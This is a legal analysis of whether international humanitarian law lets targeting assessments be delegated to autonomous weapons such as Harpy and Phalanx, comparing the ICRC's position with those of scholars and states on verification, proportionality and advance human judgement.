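# Delegating legal assessments to autonomous weapons: what humans must decide before an attack and during it

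## What the law requires to be assessed, and what an autonomous weapon changes

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, requires an attacker to check that a target is lawful and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with what the attack would achieve. Because an autonomous weapon selects its specific target only after activation, governments, lawyers and armed forces disagree about who makes these assessments and when.

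Suppose an air force wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars but does not know where they are. It uses a loitering munition, an unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and can circle over an area for hours in search of a target. Before launch, the operator loads a library of enemy radar signals and marks out the area to search. Ninety minutes after launch, a radar in that area starts to transmit, the signal matches an entry in the library, and the munition dives onto the antenna. When the munition took off, nobody on the launching side knew whether the radar it would hit would be in an empty field or beside a block of flats.

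### What an attacker must assess

Most of the relevant rules are in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. These rules depend on what counts as a military objective. Article 52(2) defines one as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An air-defence radar is a military objective by nature. A hotel can become one through its use while troops are staying there.

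Five duties matter most for autonomous weapons. The rule numbers in the table come from a study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, matches these rules to the treaty articles.

| What the attacker must do | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule | What the answer depends on in the radar case |
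|---|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no rule protects it | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 | Whether this particular transmitter is an enemy military radar |
| Take all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 | Whether another weapon could do the job with less danger to civilians |
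| Refrain from an attack that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 and 18 | Who and what is near the radar when the munition strikes, and what the loss of the radar is worth by then |
| Call off or suspend an attack once it emerges that the target is unlawful or that civilian harm would be excessive | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 | Whether anyone can notice the change and still stop the munition |
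| Choose, among targets that offer a similar military advantage, the one that endangers civilians least | Article 57(3) | 21 | Which radars are in the area and what surrounds each of them |

Treaty articles bind only the states that have joined the treaty, while customary rules bind all states. The difference matters here because the United States and Israel, which developed the two weapons described below, have not joined the Protocol.

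The third row is the proportionality rule. Article 51(5)(b), reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, classes an attack as indiscriminate if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attacker must therefore forecast both the harm and the advantage. The harm includes all that is reasonably foreseeable, even indirect harm such as the consequences of damaging a city's critical infrastructure. The advantage must be substantial and relatively close, and a hypothetical benefit does not count.

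The military advantage of a strike can depend on more than the single target. If an air force sends loitering munitions against radars as part of a larger operation to break an air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that it may value each radar by its contribution to that operation. Without such a connection, it must weigh each strike separately. Two identical radars can therefore justify different amounts of expected civilian harm, and the value of a single radar can fall within days.

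### Who must make the assessments, and how well

Article 57(2)(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) recounts that Switzerland and Austria wanted to confine these words to the higher levels of command when states negotiated the Protocol. State practice has applied them more widely. The British military manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Its test is whether the person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out. Under that test, both the commander who picks the search area and the operator who activates the munition could be addressees. The duties to cancel an attack and to choose the least dangerous target name no addressee, so on a natural reading they extend to whoever is in a position to perform them.

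The duty to take precautions is a duty of conduct, which means that the attacker must make an effort but need not guarantee the outcome. The ICRC's 1973 draft offered negotiators two versions of the verification rule. The first said that attackers "shall ensure" that they have identified their targets as military objectives, and the second required them to take all reasonable steps to do so. Britain objected that the first version would create an unrealistic absolute duty. Belgium used a distinction from civil law to class precautions as an obligation of means rather than result. The conference settled on "everything feasible", so an attacker who does everything feasible to verify a target and still hits a civilian object has not breached the duty to verify.

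Feasible means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. According to Sari, an attacker may take into account the danger to troops who would have to gather more information, competing demands on scarce reconnaissance, and which weapons are available. For the choice of weapon, the ICRC also includes the need to save certain weapons for later attacks on more important targets, or on targets where the risk to civilians is greater. An army with surveillance drones overhead must therefore do more than an army without them. But the proportionality rule does not depend on feasibility, so an attacker who expects excessive harm must refrain even if no better way of attacking exists.

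States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway asks that the target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires a good-faith belief and excludes attacks based on mere speculation. Sari thinks the search for a fixed threshold is misconceived, because the tolerable level of doubt varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. That seems right for a person who considers one target at a time. It is harder to apply to the loitering munition, because someone has to set in advance how closely a signal must match the library before the munition attacks, and that one setting will then apply to targets that differ widely in value and surroundings.

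Courts judge proportionality by the standard of a reasonable commander with the information available at the time. The usual formulation comes from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose 2003 trial judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Three years earlier, a committee that examined NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor had suggested that the weighing be done as a "reasonable military commander" would do it. Courts judge mistakes about a target's status in much the same way. In Radovan Karadžić's 2019 appeal, Sari reports, the judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the enemy was using the object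 for military action.

Under this standard, a high death toll does not prove a violation if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and an attack that looked excessive beforehand is not excused because few people died. Commanders also cannot rely on ignorance as an excuse, because they must base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them and do what is feasible to obtain it. But the test compares what a real person expected from an attack with what a reasonable person would have expected. In the radar case, the operator had no expectation about that particular radar and what was near it, only a general one about whatever the munition might find in the area. Much of the dispute is about whether that general expectation is enough.

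### What makes a weapon autonomous

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the definition given at the outset the "standard view" and attribute it to the US Department of Defense, the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many scholars. The American version expressly includes weapons that an operator can supervise and override, provided that they can select and engage targets after activation without further input. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence, since the ICRC notes that the technology may be rudimentary. Lundgren and Wood point out that the definition covers missile-interception systems that have existed for decades, and even landmines. Delegates to the talks in Geneva still argue about what it should cover.

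People decide beforehand what kind of thing an autonomous weapon should attack, so saying that the weapon "selects" targets can mislead. They express their decision as a target profile, which is a stored description of a type of target, such as its shape, heat pattern, radar signature, or speed and direction. After activation, the sensors measure the surroundings, the software compares the measurements with the profile, and a match triggers the use of force. The profile contains only physical properties, and no sensor measures whether an object makes an effective contribution to military action. The people who drew up the profile made the judgement that connects the measured properties to the legal category.

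Perhaps the best-known example is Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that the US Navy developed as a ship's last defence against incoming missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. In automatic mode, the radar searches around the ship for approaching objects. The computer evaluates the threat from each object it detects, essentially from its speed and course, and tracks those that meet the criteria. The gun then opens fire, and the system assesses whether it has destroyed the target. Sari notes that the operator contributes nothing during this engagement cycle. The crew's contribution comes earlier, when it switches the system on in a particular place against a particular kind of threat. The crew can still intervene during the cycle, because militaries generally keep such close-in defences under human supervision, with the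 means to cancel or suspend an attack.

Harpy is the real counterpart of the radar case. Israel Aerospace Industries builds it for attacks on air defences, and on the manufacturer's account it works as follows:

1. Before launch, the crew programs the munition with a loitering area. A database on board holds the signatures of known hostile air-defence radars.
2. The munition flies to the area and circles there while its sensor listens for radar emissions.
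3. When it detects an emission, the software compares the signature with the database.
4. If the signature matches, the munition dives at the source and destroys it, without asking anyone for confirmation.
5. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the munition breaks off the attack automatically.

Harpy can search for about two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles after launch, and the crew does not need to know beforehand where any radar is. An ordinary anti-radiation missile also homes on emissions, but it is fired at a radar that people have already located and chosen, and the seeker only improves the aim.

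Sari regards Harpy as a conservative use of autonomy. Its target profile consists of the hostile emission, which is also the feature that defines the class of target, so a match leaves little room for a separate judgement about what the object is. This argument is persuasive about target verification but much less so about proportionality, because the emission does not indicate who is near the antenna, and none of the five steps involves measuring that.

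### What the operator does not know

Users of an autonomous weapon do not choose, and will probably not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, exactly when and where it will happen, or who and what else it will affect. The ICRC believes this makes it difficult to comply with the law in a way that other weapons do to a lesser degree or not at all.

How much the operator knows before an attack depends on the weapon. The Phalanx crew does not know which missile will come or when, but it knows that anything the gun engages will be close to the ship and heading towards it, usually over open water, and it is on board to see what happens. The Harpy crew knows the type of target and the boundaries of the search area. It does not know how many radars are there, whether one stands on the edge of a village, or whether the strike will come after ten minutes or two hours. By the second hour,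 a road that was empty at launch may be full of people leaving the village. If two radars are transmitting, the duty to prefer the target whose attack would endanger civilians less still applies, but no member of the crew will see the choice between them.

An artillery officer also fires on incomplete information, and facts can change while a shell is in the air. But the officer has a particular target in mind, at a particular place, and can ask each legal question about that target, while the Harpy crew can ask them only about a range of possible strikes.

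### Software that only recommends targets

Armed forces also use what lawyers call decision-support systems, software that proposes targets but applies no force itself. Project Maven, a programme of the US Department of Defense, detects and classifies objects in aerial video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telecommunications, images and location data to suggest targets. Some of these systems do the same kind of matching as Harpy, but a person makes at least one decision between their output and any use of force, and can examine an identified target at a known place when making it.

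The protection may be weak in practice. Sari observes that such tools can reduce the operator's role to confirming what the software has proposed. Even so, the person who approves the strike clearly decides upon an attack, so the law binds someone who knows the target when they act. With an autonomous weapon, the last necessary human act is activation, and the weapon selects the particular target afterwards.

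The dispute about delegation is therefore about who may make the assessment and when. The first question is whether a person must judge that a target is lawful and the expected harm acceptable, or whether a machine's output can replace that judgement. The second is whether an assessment made at activation, covering every strike that might follow, satisfies the law, or whether a person or a machine must assess the actual target once the weapon has found it.

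## The view that legal judgement must stay with humans

The ICRC believes that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful. The 2026 edition of its position paper says that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". In the ICRC's view, machines may perform technical tasks, but a person must judge whether an object is a military objective and whether the technical processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

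### The ICRC's argument

The paper makes the case over several chapters. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. The rules on attacks bind people. States and armed groups are abstract entities that act only through human beings, and some of the rules expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. Whether a person or object is a lawful target depends on context and on values, and the answer can change quickly.
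3. A target profile holds a fixed set of measurable properties, while the signs that bear on legal status have no fixed list. No profile can therefore hold every relevant sign.
4. So a human must judge whether a strike would be lawful.
5. Nobody intervenes between activation and strike, so the human must make that judgement before activation.

The last step is demanding because the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The ICRC accepts that this is possible only under strict limits on how people use the weapon.

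Surrender is the ICRC's main example of a sign that no target profile can capture. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering, or who are defenceless because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. But states have never agreed on a single way to surrender. Belgium and France regard a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The two may look much the same in sensor data. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get medical help, and can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds.

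Whether a civilian may be attacked sometimes depends entirely on what they intend. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to make money remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection for as long as the theft lasts.

Objects raise the same problem. If an army requisitions a civilian truck to carry soldiers to the front, the truck is a military objective only while the army uses it this way. Destroying it at any other time is unlikely to offer a military advantage. A target profile based on the truck's shape would still match it after the army returned it, and would also match similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. By contrast, a merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of an enemy submarine. The ICRC therefore allows people to classify objects in advance "to some extent", but only if they are military by nature.

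These examples are good evidence that a simple profile is a poor guide to legal status, but weaker evidence that only a human can judge it. Diego Mauri, whose book on autonomous weapons Sari cites, objects that the argument from context "proves too much" because it is really an argument about technology, which may improve. Shany and Shereshevsky, law professors who oppose such weapons, concede that critics cannot rule out machines that one day comply with the law. If software came to recognise surrender as reliably as an infantryman does, the surrender example would no longer support the case for human judgement.

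The word "never" therefore has to rest on the claim that the rules bind people. That claim is surely right, but it leaves open what tools people may use to comply. One argument for requiring human judgement comes from the text of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to presume civilian status in case of doubt. Damian Copeland, another writer whom Sari discusses, thinks that words such as "doubt" refer to distinctly human thought. Sari answers that a weapon gives effect to the presumption if it holds fire when its confidence in a match is too low. To rebut him, the ICRC's side needs a reason why the judging itself has to be human.

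### Discretion as a human task

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, offer such a reason and conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful. Lieblich presented their reasoning to government delegates in Geneva in April 2016, in a talk titled *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*. He argued that the usual debate is circular. Critics say machines will make too many mistakes, and optimists reply that better machines will make fewer. Critics who instead appeal to human dignity have to accept that more people may die merely so that a person makes the decision.

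Lieblich looks for a solution in administrative law, which governs how officials use public power over individuals. He argues that in most modern wars, a state fights an armed group in territory where no effective government protects the inhabitants. The attacking state decides their fate, so it exercises something like executive power over them and owes them some of what officials owe the public. In particular, officials must consider each case on its merits and may not "fetter" their discretion by committing themselves in advance to a fixed rule. This shows respect for the individual, and it leads to better decisions in the long run because nobody can foresee every complication.

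Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Lieblich reads this as a duty to exercise discretion continuously until someone pulls the trigger. An autonomous weapon follows its program and cannot reconsider, so whoever launches it has bound their discretion in advance.

He also deals with several replies:

- **The programmers exercised discretion when they wrote the software.** Lieblich says that this describes the problem, because they exercised it before the case arose.
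- **The commander exercised discretion at launch.** The commander is unlikely to be able to predict what the weapon will do. If the commander can predict it exactly, the weapon is too simple to meet the law's complex standards.
- **The weapon can stop when a situation is too complex.** To recognise that a situation is complex already takes discretion.
- **People can adjust the weapon until the last minute.** Then it may not be autonomous at all.

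The second of these answers is strong against a weapon that hunts people in a town, but much weaker against the Phalanx gun on a warship at sea, whose crew knows roughly what it will fire at. The gun's simplicity does no harm there because little needs judging. The appeal to respect for the individual also has little force when the target is an incoming missile. Lieblich considers deserts and the open sea, and replies that someone must still determine whether a particular soldier is out of action. That reply applies to attacks on soldiers in such places, but not to attacks on missiles.

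The legal foundation is also open to challenge. Lieblich acknowledges that IHL does not refer directly to administrative law, and many lawyers would hesitate to read so much into the words "constant care". Soldiers also act under orders and rules of engagement that leave them little discretion, although they can still refuse a manifestly unlawful order. And his conclusion applies only as long as machines lack "true" discretion, which he thinks requires a humanlike ability to reflect on one's own thinking. So even one of the strictest versions of this view does not, at least in theory, rule out a machine that could exercise such discretion.

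Sebastian Wuschka reaches a similar result from the proportionality rule alone. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Proportionality assessments under IHL* (2015), a post on an international-law blog, he starts from the reasonable commander, whose standard leaves a margin within which careful commanders may decide differently. Rules of engagement narrow that margin, and programmers could write them into a weapon, but something would still have to choose within what is left. Wuschka considers three ways in which a machine might do so and rejects them all:

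- Programmers could provide for every possible situation. Wuschka thinks this is unfeasible, because nobody can foresee everything that might happen on a battlefield.
- They could fix in advance how many civilian casualties each type of target justifies. But a senior leader may be worth more than another soldier, and the value of either depends on the state of the whole conflict.
- The machine could choose at random among the permitted options, on the theory that human commanders also differ arbitrarily. Wuschka considers this incompatible with the right to life, and adds that commanders fill the margin with their conscience.

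Wuschka finds support in the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. A machine cannot consult the public conscience, so he concludes that, "as a matter of law", nobody may entrust it with proportionality assessments.

Even if he is right, it does not follow that every use of an autonomous weapon is unlawful. Rebecca Crootof, replying on Völkerrechtsblog (2015), agrees that present-day machines cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but denies that their use is therefore a violation in itself. Rieke Arendt argued similarly the following month, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015), that a weapon incapable of this weighing may still attack where it is likely to cause no civilian harm. She also doubts that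 the Martens Clause binds individual targeting decisions. Her first point seems decisive against a total ban based on proportionality, since there is no civilian harm to weigh when a munition hits a radar in an empty desert.

Other writers arrive at a ban or near-ban for different reasons. Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, argues that distinction and proportionality make autonomous weapons lawful only in the rarest of circumstances, and so restricted that they would be useless. He defines these weapons narrowly, classing automated sentry guns as merely "automated" and saying that no state had yet used a truly autonomous weapon in combat. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a prohibition. Its 2016 memorandum with the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, says that people should control individual attacks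 as well as overall operations, and that only a prohibition can guarantee this. This is mainly an argument for a new rule. By contrast, Wood (2025) argues that the principle of distinction limits when, where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket prohibition of existing or near-future ones.

A newer argument, made by Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) in *Programmed to Obey*, opposes autonomous weapons even if they would follow the rules better than people. The law permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it, and a human soldier can decline to shoot when shooting would be lawful. But this argument concerns restraint beyond what the law demands, so it does less to show that a person must make the assessments the law requires.

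### One human judgement for each attack

Richard Moyes, of the British organisation Article 36, looks for the answer in the structure of the existing rules. Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and its director told delegates in Geneva that commanders must judge the legality of attacks case by case (Nash, 2014, *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*). Moyes made the argument more fully at an ICRC expert meeting in 2016.

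Moyes (2016), in the meeting report *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns against treating machines as if they applied the law. A weapon that fires at the heat patterns of armoured vehicles carries out a process that a commander anticipated when judging whether the planned attack was lawful, but it does not apply a legal rule itself. Moyes therefore emphasises the word "attacks" in the phrase "individual attacks". Additional Protocol I attaches its duties to "attacks", requires each attack to have a specific military objective, and defines a military objective by the circumstances at the time. Since the duties fall on people, a person must make a legal judgement about each attack and have some form of control to act on that judgement. A machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

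Moyes explicitly says that his argument does not depend on how capable machines become. In his view, programming a machine to make the judgement would abandon human agency over the law, however good the program was. His argument therefore supports the word "never" better than the examples of the surrendering soldier and the truck do.

This view does not require a separate decision for every shot. Moyes accepts that one attack can involve several strikes on several objects, as long as it has boundaries in space, time and concept. If commanders judged only the legality of a whole campaign, they could approve one that looked acceptable overall but contained many unlawful strikes. He fears that autonomous weapons will encourage armed forces to stretch the idea of an attack until one judgement covers far more than it should. A briefing from the Geneva Academy, a research centre for humanitarian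 law, similarly argues that people must bound every attack in space and time so that they can recognise changed circumstances and adjust.

Moyes uses a group of enemy fighting vehicles to illustrate the difficulty. If a commander knows the area and that the group is within it, one judgement might reasonably cover strikes on each vehicle. As the vehicles spread over a wider area, the commander knows less about their surroundings, until a single judgement is no longer reasonable. Moyes admits that the law alone does not determine where that point lies.

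This gap is serious because the argument depends on how large an attack may be. The ICRC treats each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. A single human decision at launch would then cover several attacks, which Moyes does not allow. The two positions are closer than this difference suggests, because both let one judgement cover several targets that nobody has individually identified, provided the person making it knows enough about what may happen.

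### Sari's dilemma

Sari's 2026 article uses this concession to argue against the ICRC. The duty to verify, he argues, concerns the particular person or object that the weapon is about to hit, and an attacker has fully performed it only after classifying that target. In the radar case, a lawyer can confirm before launch that enemy air-defence radars, as a type, are military objectives. But someone or something must still establish that the transmitter in range belongs to that type, which can't be done at activation because there is no particular transmitter to classify yet.

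Anyone who says that humans must make every legal determination before activation therefore has two options:

- **Keep the rule without exception.** Nobody can classify the particular target before activation, so no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept this conclusion. The ICRC does not, since it proposes to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Most states do not accept it either.
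- **Allow some autonomous weapons.** The software then completes part of the verification after activation, and it is no longer true that people may never delegate a legal assessment.

Sari would take the second course and ask whether the machine can do its part well enough.

The ICRC might answer that the software performs only a technical task. Sari doubts that technical and legal tasks are so distinct. When a weapon gathers data and compares it with a profile to a set level of confidence, it is collecting information about the target and assessing how reliable that information is, which is part of what Article 57 requires.

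The dilemma also reveals a tension in the ICRC's argument. The ICRC insists on human judgement because legal status depends on context, yet the person who judges at activation may have less information about the eventual context than the weapon's sensors later collect. For example, a commander who launches a munition at noon cannot know which trucks will be carrying soldiers at two o'clock.

### Whether a judgement about a whole class is enough

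The best reply for the ICRC's side is a reconstruction from remarks by the ICRC and Moyes, neither of whom presents it as an answer to Sari. The duty in Article 57 is limited to doing everything feasible to verify the target, and nobody can inspect a radar that has not yet been found. Before launch, a person can choose a class of objects so reliably military, and an area and period so narrow, that any object matching the profile will almost certainly be lawful to attack. The person has then made every judgement that needs evaluation, and the weapon only has to detect a physical property whose legal meaning a human has already fixed.

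The ICRC's own rules on target types give this reply some support. The ICRC wants attackers to use autonomous weapons only against targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike, and it considers objects that are military by nature the safest candidates. Moyes's vehicles in a known, bounded area also fit. The reply is persuasive for the radar-hunting Harpy. Sari is right that, in a sense, its software still completes the verification, but it has no evaluation left to make.

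However, feasibility is not a complete reply. An attacker should not be able to choose a weapon that makes inspection impossible and then claim that inspection was not feasible. The ICRC says that the use of an autonomous weapon cannot justify leaving out a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely piloted drone could have reached the radar and let a person look at the surroundings first, the attacker may have had to use the drone. Sari agrees that, other things being equal, people must take part where they can verify a target more reliably than a machine can.

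The ICRC also says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues while it is under way. Suppose the attacker's own troops capture a radar an hour after launch, while it is still transmitting. The person's earlier judgement about that class of target was sound at the time but is now wrong about this radar. Judging a class of targets in advance is therefore enough only if the interval between activation and strike is very short or there is some way to stop the weapon.

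Proportionality is a harder problem for this reply, because that rule does not depend on feasibility. A person who knows only that a radar will be somewhere in a populated district cannot usefully estimate the civilian harm from each possible strike. If the whole area is empty sea or desert, the person can expect almost no civilian harm from any strike. The reply therefore works best where civilians are absent, which is also where the ICRC would confine such weapons.

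Under those conditions, the reply refutes Sari's claim that a consistent defender of human judgement must declare every autonomous weapon unlawful. But it also requires the ICRC to give up some of its wording. The ICRC can defend the view that people must make every evaluative judgement and may let a weapon make only those matches whose legal significance they have settled beforehand. On this view, people could not leave a weapon to assess the requisitioned truck, because its shape does not reveal who is using it, or the soldier whose raised arms may or may not mean surrender.

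## The view that humans judge in advance and the weapon only executes

Lawyers who defend autonomous weapons often agree with the ICRC that the law binds only people. Unlike the ICRC, they conclude that launching such a weapon doesn't delegate a legal assessment, because the weapon has no legal duties to perform. The commander judges whether the whole deployment is lawful, and the weapon carries out that decision. On this view, the only legal question is whether the commander judged reasonably on the information available.

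### Duties for people, none for weapons

Rebecca Crootof makes the argument in its simplest form in her reply to Wuschka on Völkerrechtsblog. Wuschka had asked whether a machine could meet the standard of the reasonable commander. In Crootof's view, the standard applies to the human who decides to deploy the machine, because an autonomous weapon is a weapon and not a commander. She agrees that programmers can't foresee every situation in war, but she thinks they don't have to, because the law requires only that people use a weapon lawfully given what they know when they deploy it.

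Her last claim is too strong, since the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after launch. But her main point holds. A torpedo can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and that doesn't make it unlawful.

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. Both worked at the US Naval War College and were responding to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. They accept that software will probably be unable, for the foreseeable future, to make subjective evaluations such as whether civilian harm would be excessive, but they argue that it doesn't need to, because humans still make these evaluations earlier in the targeting process. Someone considers the relevant variables, sets the limits and turns them into values that the software can check. During the mission, the software's measurements only determine when the weapon must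 break off or ask an operator for guidance. Schmitt and Thurnher compare these limits to rules of engagement, which are often stricter than the law, and they expect armed forces to set them cautiously because no human is present.

For Schmitt and Thurnher, the decisive moment comes when a commander orders the weapon into battle. The commander needs to know its range, its blast radius and the values others have programmed into it. A commander who can't adjust those values has to decide whether the weapon will perform lawfully with them in that place, and should not use it there if it won't.

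In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that the rules on attacks bind combatants and parties to a conflict and "do not impose duties on machines". It took the wording of the rules from its Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, where "combatants" is the subject of each rule. No single combatant has to perform every duty. For example, one commander may have the authority to decide whether a precaution is feasible, while a separate unit warns civilians.

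The American position has changed little since 2017. In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the United States called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons, and in a 2025 submission to the United Nations it maintained that this law already governs weapons that use AI. Cherry (2021) similarly concludes that existing law, together with responsible state policy and practice, gives commanders sufficient control.

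The United States also said in a 2024 submission that the most important issue is that people can rely on these weapons to select and engage targets. Such reliance can be reasonable or unreasonable. Marco Sassòli, a specialist in the law of war, makes it conditional on humans setting the parameters and ensuring that the weapon has the information it needs to apply them. For example, a weapon cannot follow an instruction to hold fire when civilians are nearby if its sensors cannot detect civilians.

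Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, drew on government proposals and a workshop with 27 legal experts. They found that states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to inform, support and implement the judgements that the law requires. States also widely agree that this reliance has limits, but not on where the limits lie or how far in advance a user can fulfil the legal duties. The argument that a weapon is only a tool establishes who has those duties, but it does not resolve these disagreements, because a commander can have a duty and still perform it too early to be of any use.

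### What an advance judgement contains

An advance judgement is a legal assessment that a human makes before the weapon is activated, meant to cover its later strikes. In the radar case at the start of this report, the commander would have to decide at least six things. Schmitt and Thurnher discuss most of them, but not in a single list.

The commander first chooses a class of target, such as enemy air-defence radars, which are a good choice because they are military by nature. But Article 51(4)(a) of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective". Bruun and colleagues report that some lawyers think a class of targets is specific enough, while others insist that, for autonomous weapons, the phrase must mean one particular target. If the stricter reading is right, launching the weapon against a class of targets is unlawful, however narrowly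 the commander defines the class.

The commander must also decide how probable a match must be before the weapon attacks. As a rule of thumb, Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that it should hold fire whenever a reasonable attacker with the same information would. Software could assign values to what the sensors detect, lowering the probability of a lawful target if the person is small and so may be a child, and raising it if the person is holding a weapon. Soldiers can tolerate more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet area, so a weapon with a fixed threshold might be lawful to use only on the battlefield. Even a 95 per cent match means little unless testing has shown how often the weapon misidentifies, for example, a civilian transmitter as a military one.

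The search area has to fit what the commander knows about the people in it. Schmitt and Thurnher think a weapon unable to tell civilians from soldiers can be lawful where there are no civilians, provided its range, endurance or programming keeps it out of areas with civilians. They also expect the attacker to send a surveillance drone ahead to narrow down the enemy's location, if one is available and the risk to it is not too great.

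Few places stay empty of civilians for long, so the commander must also limit how long the weapon can operate. The ninety minutes that passed before the munition found its radar might be acceptable over a desert but far too long near a road that refugees use. Schmitt and Thurnher warn that the longer a weapon operates without new human input, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes.

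A commander could also set a limit on the civilian harm they will accept for each type of target, but this only works if the weapon can estimate the harm before it strikes. Harpy cannot, so the commander must make the whole judgement about civilian harm when choosing the area and time.

Finally, the commander decides what should make the weapon hold fire, such as the radar no longer transmitting, the time running out, or the sensors detecting something unexpected. The weapon must also use the sensors it has. For example, if a weapon's sensors can tell military from civilian aircraft, Schmitt and Thurnher would consider it unlawful to switch them off and send the weapon into airspace that airliners might use.

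The six decisions depend on one another. A crude target profile may be enough for ten minutes over open sea, but even a precise one may not be enough over a town. None of the six settles whether to use an autonomous weapon at all. Schmitt and Thurnher regard the duty to choose the least harmful weapon as the key to the controversy. Although they oppose a ban, they believe the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if one under human control would cause less civilian harm, with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator.

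### A known target and a short flight

The argument is easiest to accept for a planned strike. Suppose surveillance aircraft have watched an enemy anti-aircraft missile launcher in a field for an hour, and nobody but its crew is within several hundred metres. An operator fires a missile that will arrive in ninety seconds. On the way, the missile's computer compares the launcher's emissions with a stored library and steers towards them.

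People answer every legal question before they launch this missile. They have seen the target and know that it is military, what surrounds it and what military advantage its destruction would bring, and they have had the chance to consider other weapons. The facts could still change in the ninety seconds after launch, as they might with an artillery shell. The software does not choose what the missile attacks and only makes it less likely to miss. The United States, which uses much the same example, says that the legal analysis is almost identical to that for a "dumb" weapon. If the software is reliable, using it could count as a precaution. Sari also accepts that an operator who has already chosen a specific target must verify it before launch.

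However, this missile is barely an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon would call it semi-autonomous, because it is intended to engage only a target that an operator has selected. A better test needs a weapon that selects which target to attack. Suppose twelve enemy tanks are parked in a walled depot, surveillance shows no civilians in or near it, and a munition will arrive within two minutes and attack whichever tank gives off the most heat.

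The commander does not know which tank that will be, but any of the twelve would be a lawful target of roughly the same value, with no civilians nearby. The weapon's choice makes no legal difference. The assessment is complete before launch because the same answer holds for every strike that the weapon could carry out, and two minutes leave little time for the answer to change. (Even this weapon may count as semi-autonomous in American terms, because an operator has selected the group.)

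According to Crootof, a commander may authorise an autonomous weapon after determining that any action it might take, within a defined area and a limited time, would comply with the proportionality rule. This is very close to the ICRC's demand that the user be satisfied about every possible strike. Crootof and the ICRC disagree about the theory, but they would probably allow many of the same launches.

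### A weapon that searches for hours

Crootof thinks Harpy can meet her condition too. She argues that the programmed limits on target, area and time allow a commander to evaluate proportionality in advance. But the commander can do so only if they know enough about the whole area for as long as the munition is in the air.

Armed forces already use weapons that search in this way. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, note that armed forces have used loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, and argue that these weapons set problematic precedents for human control.

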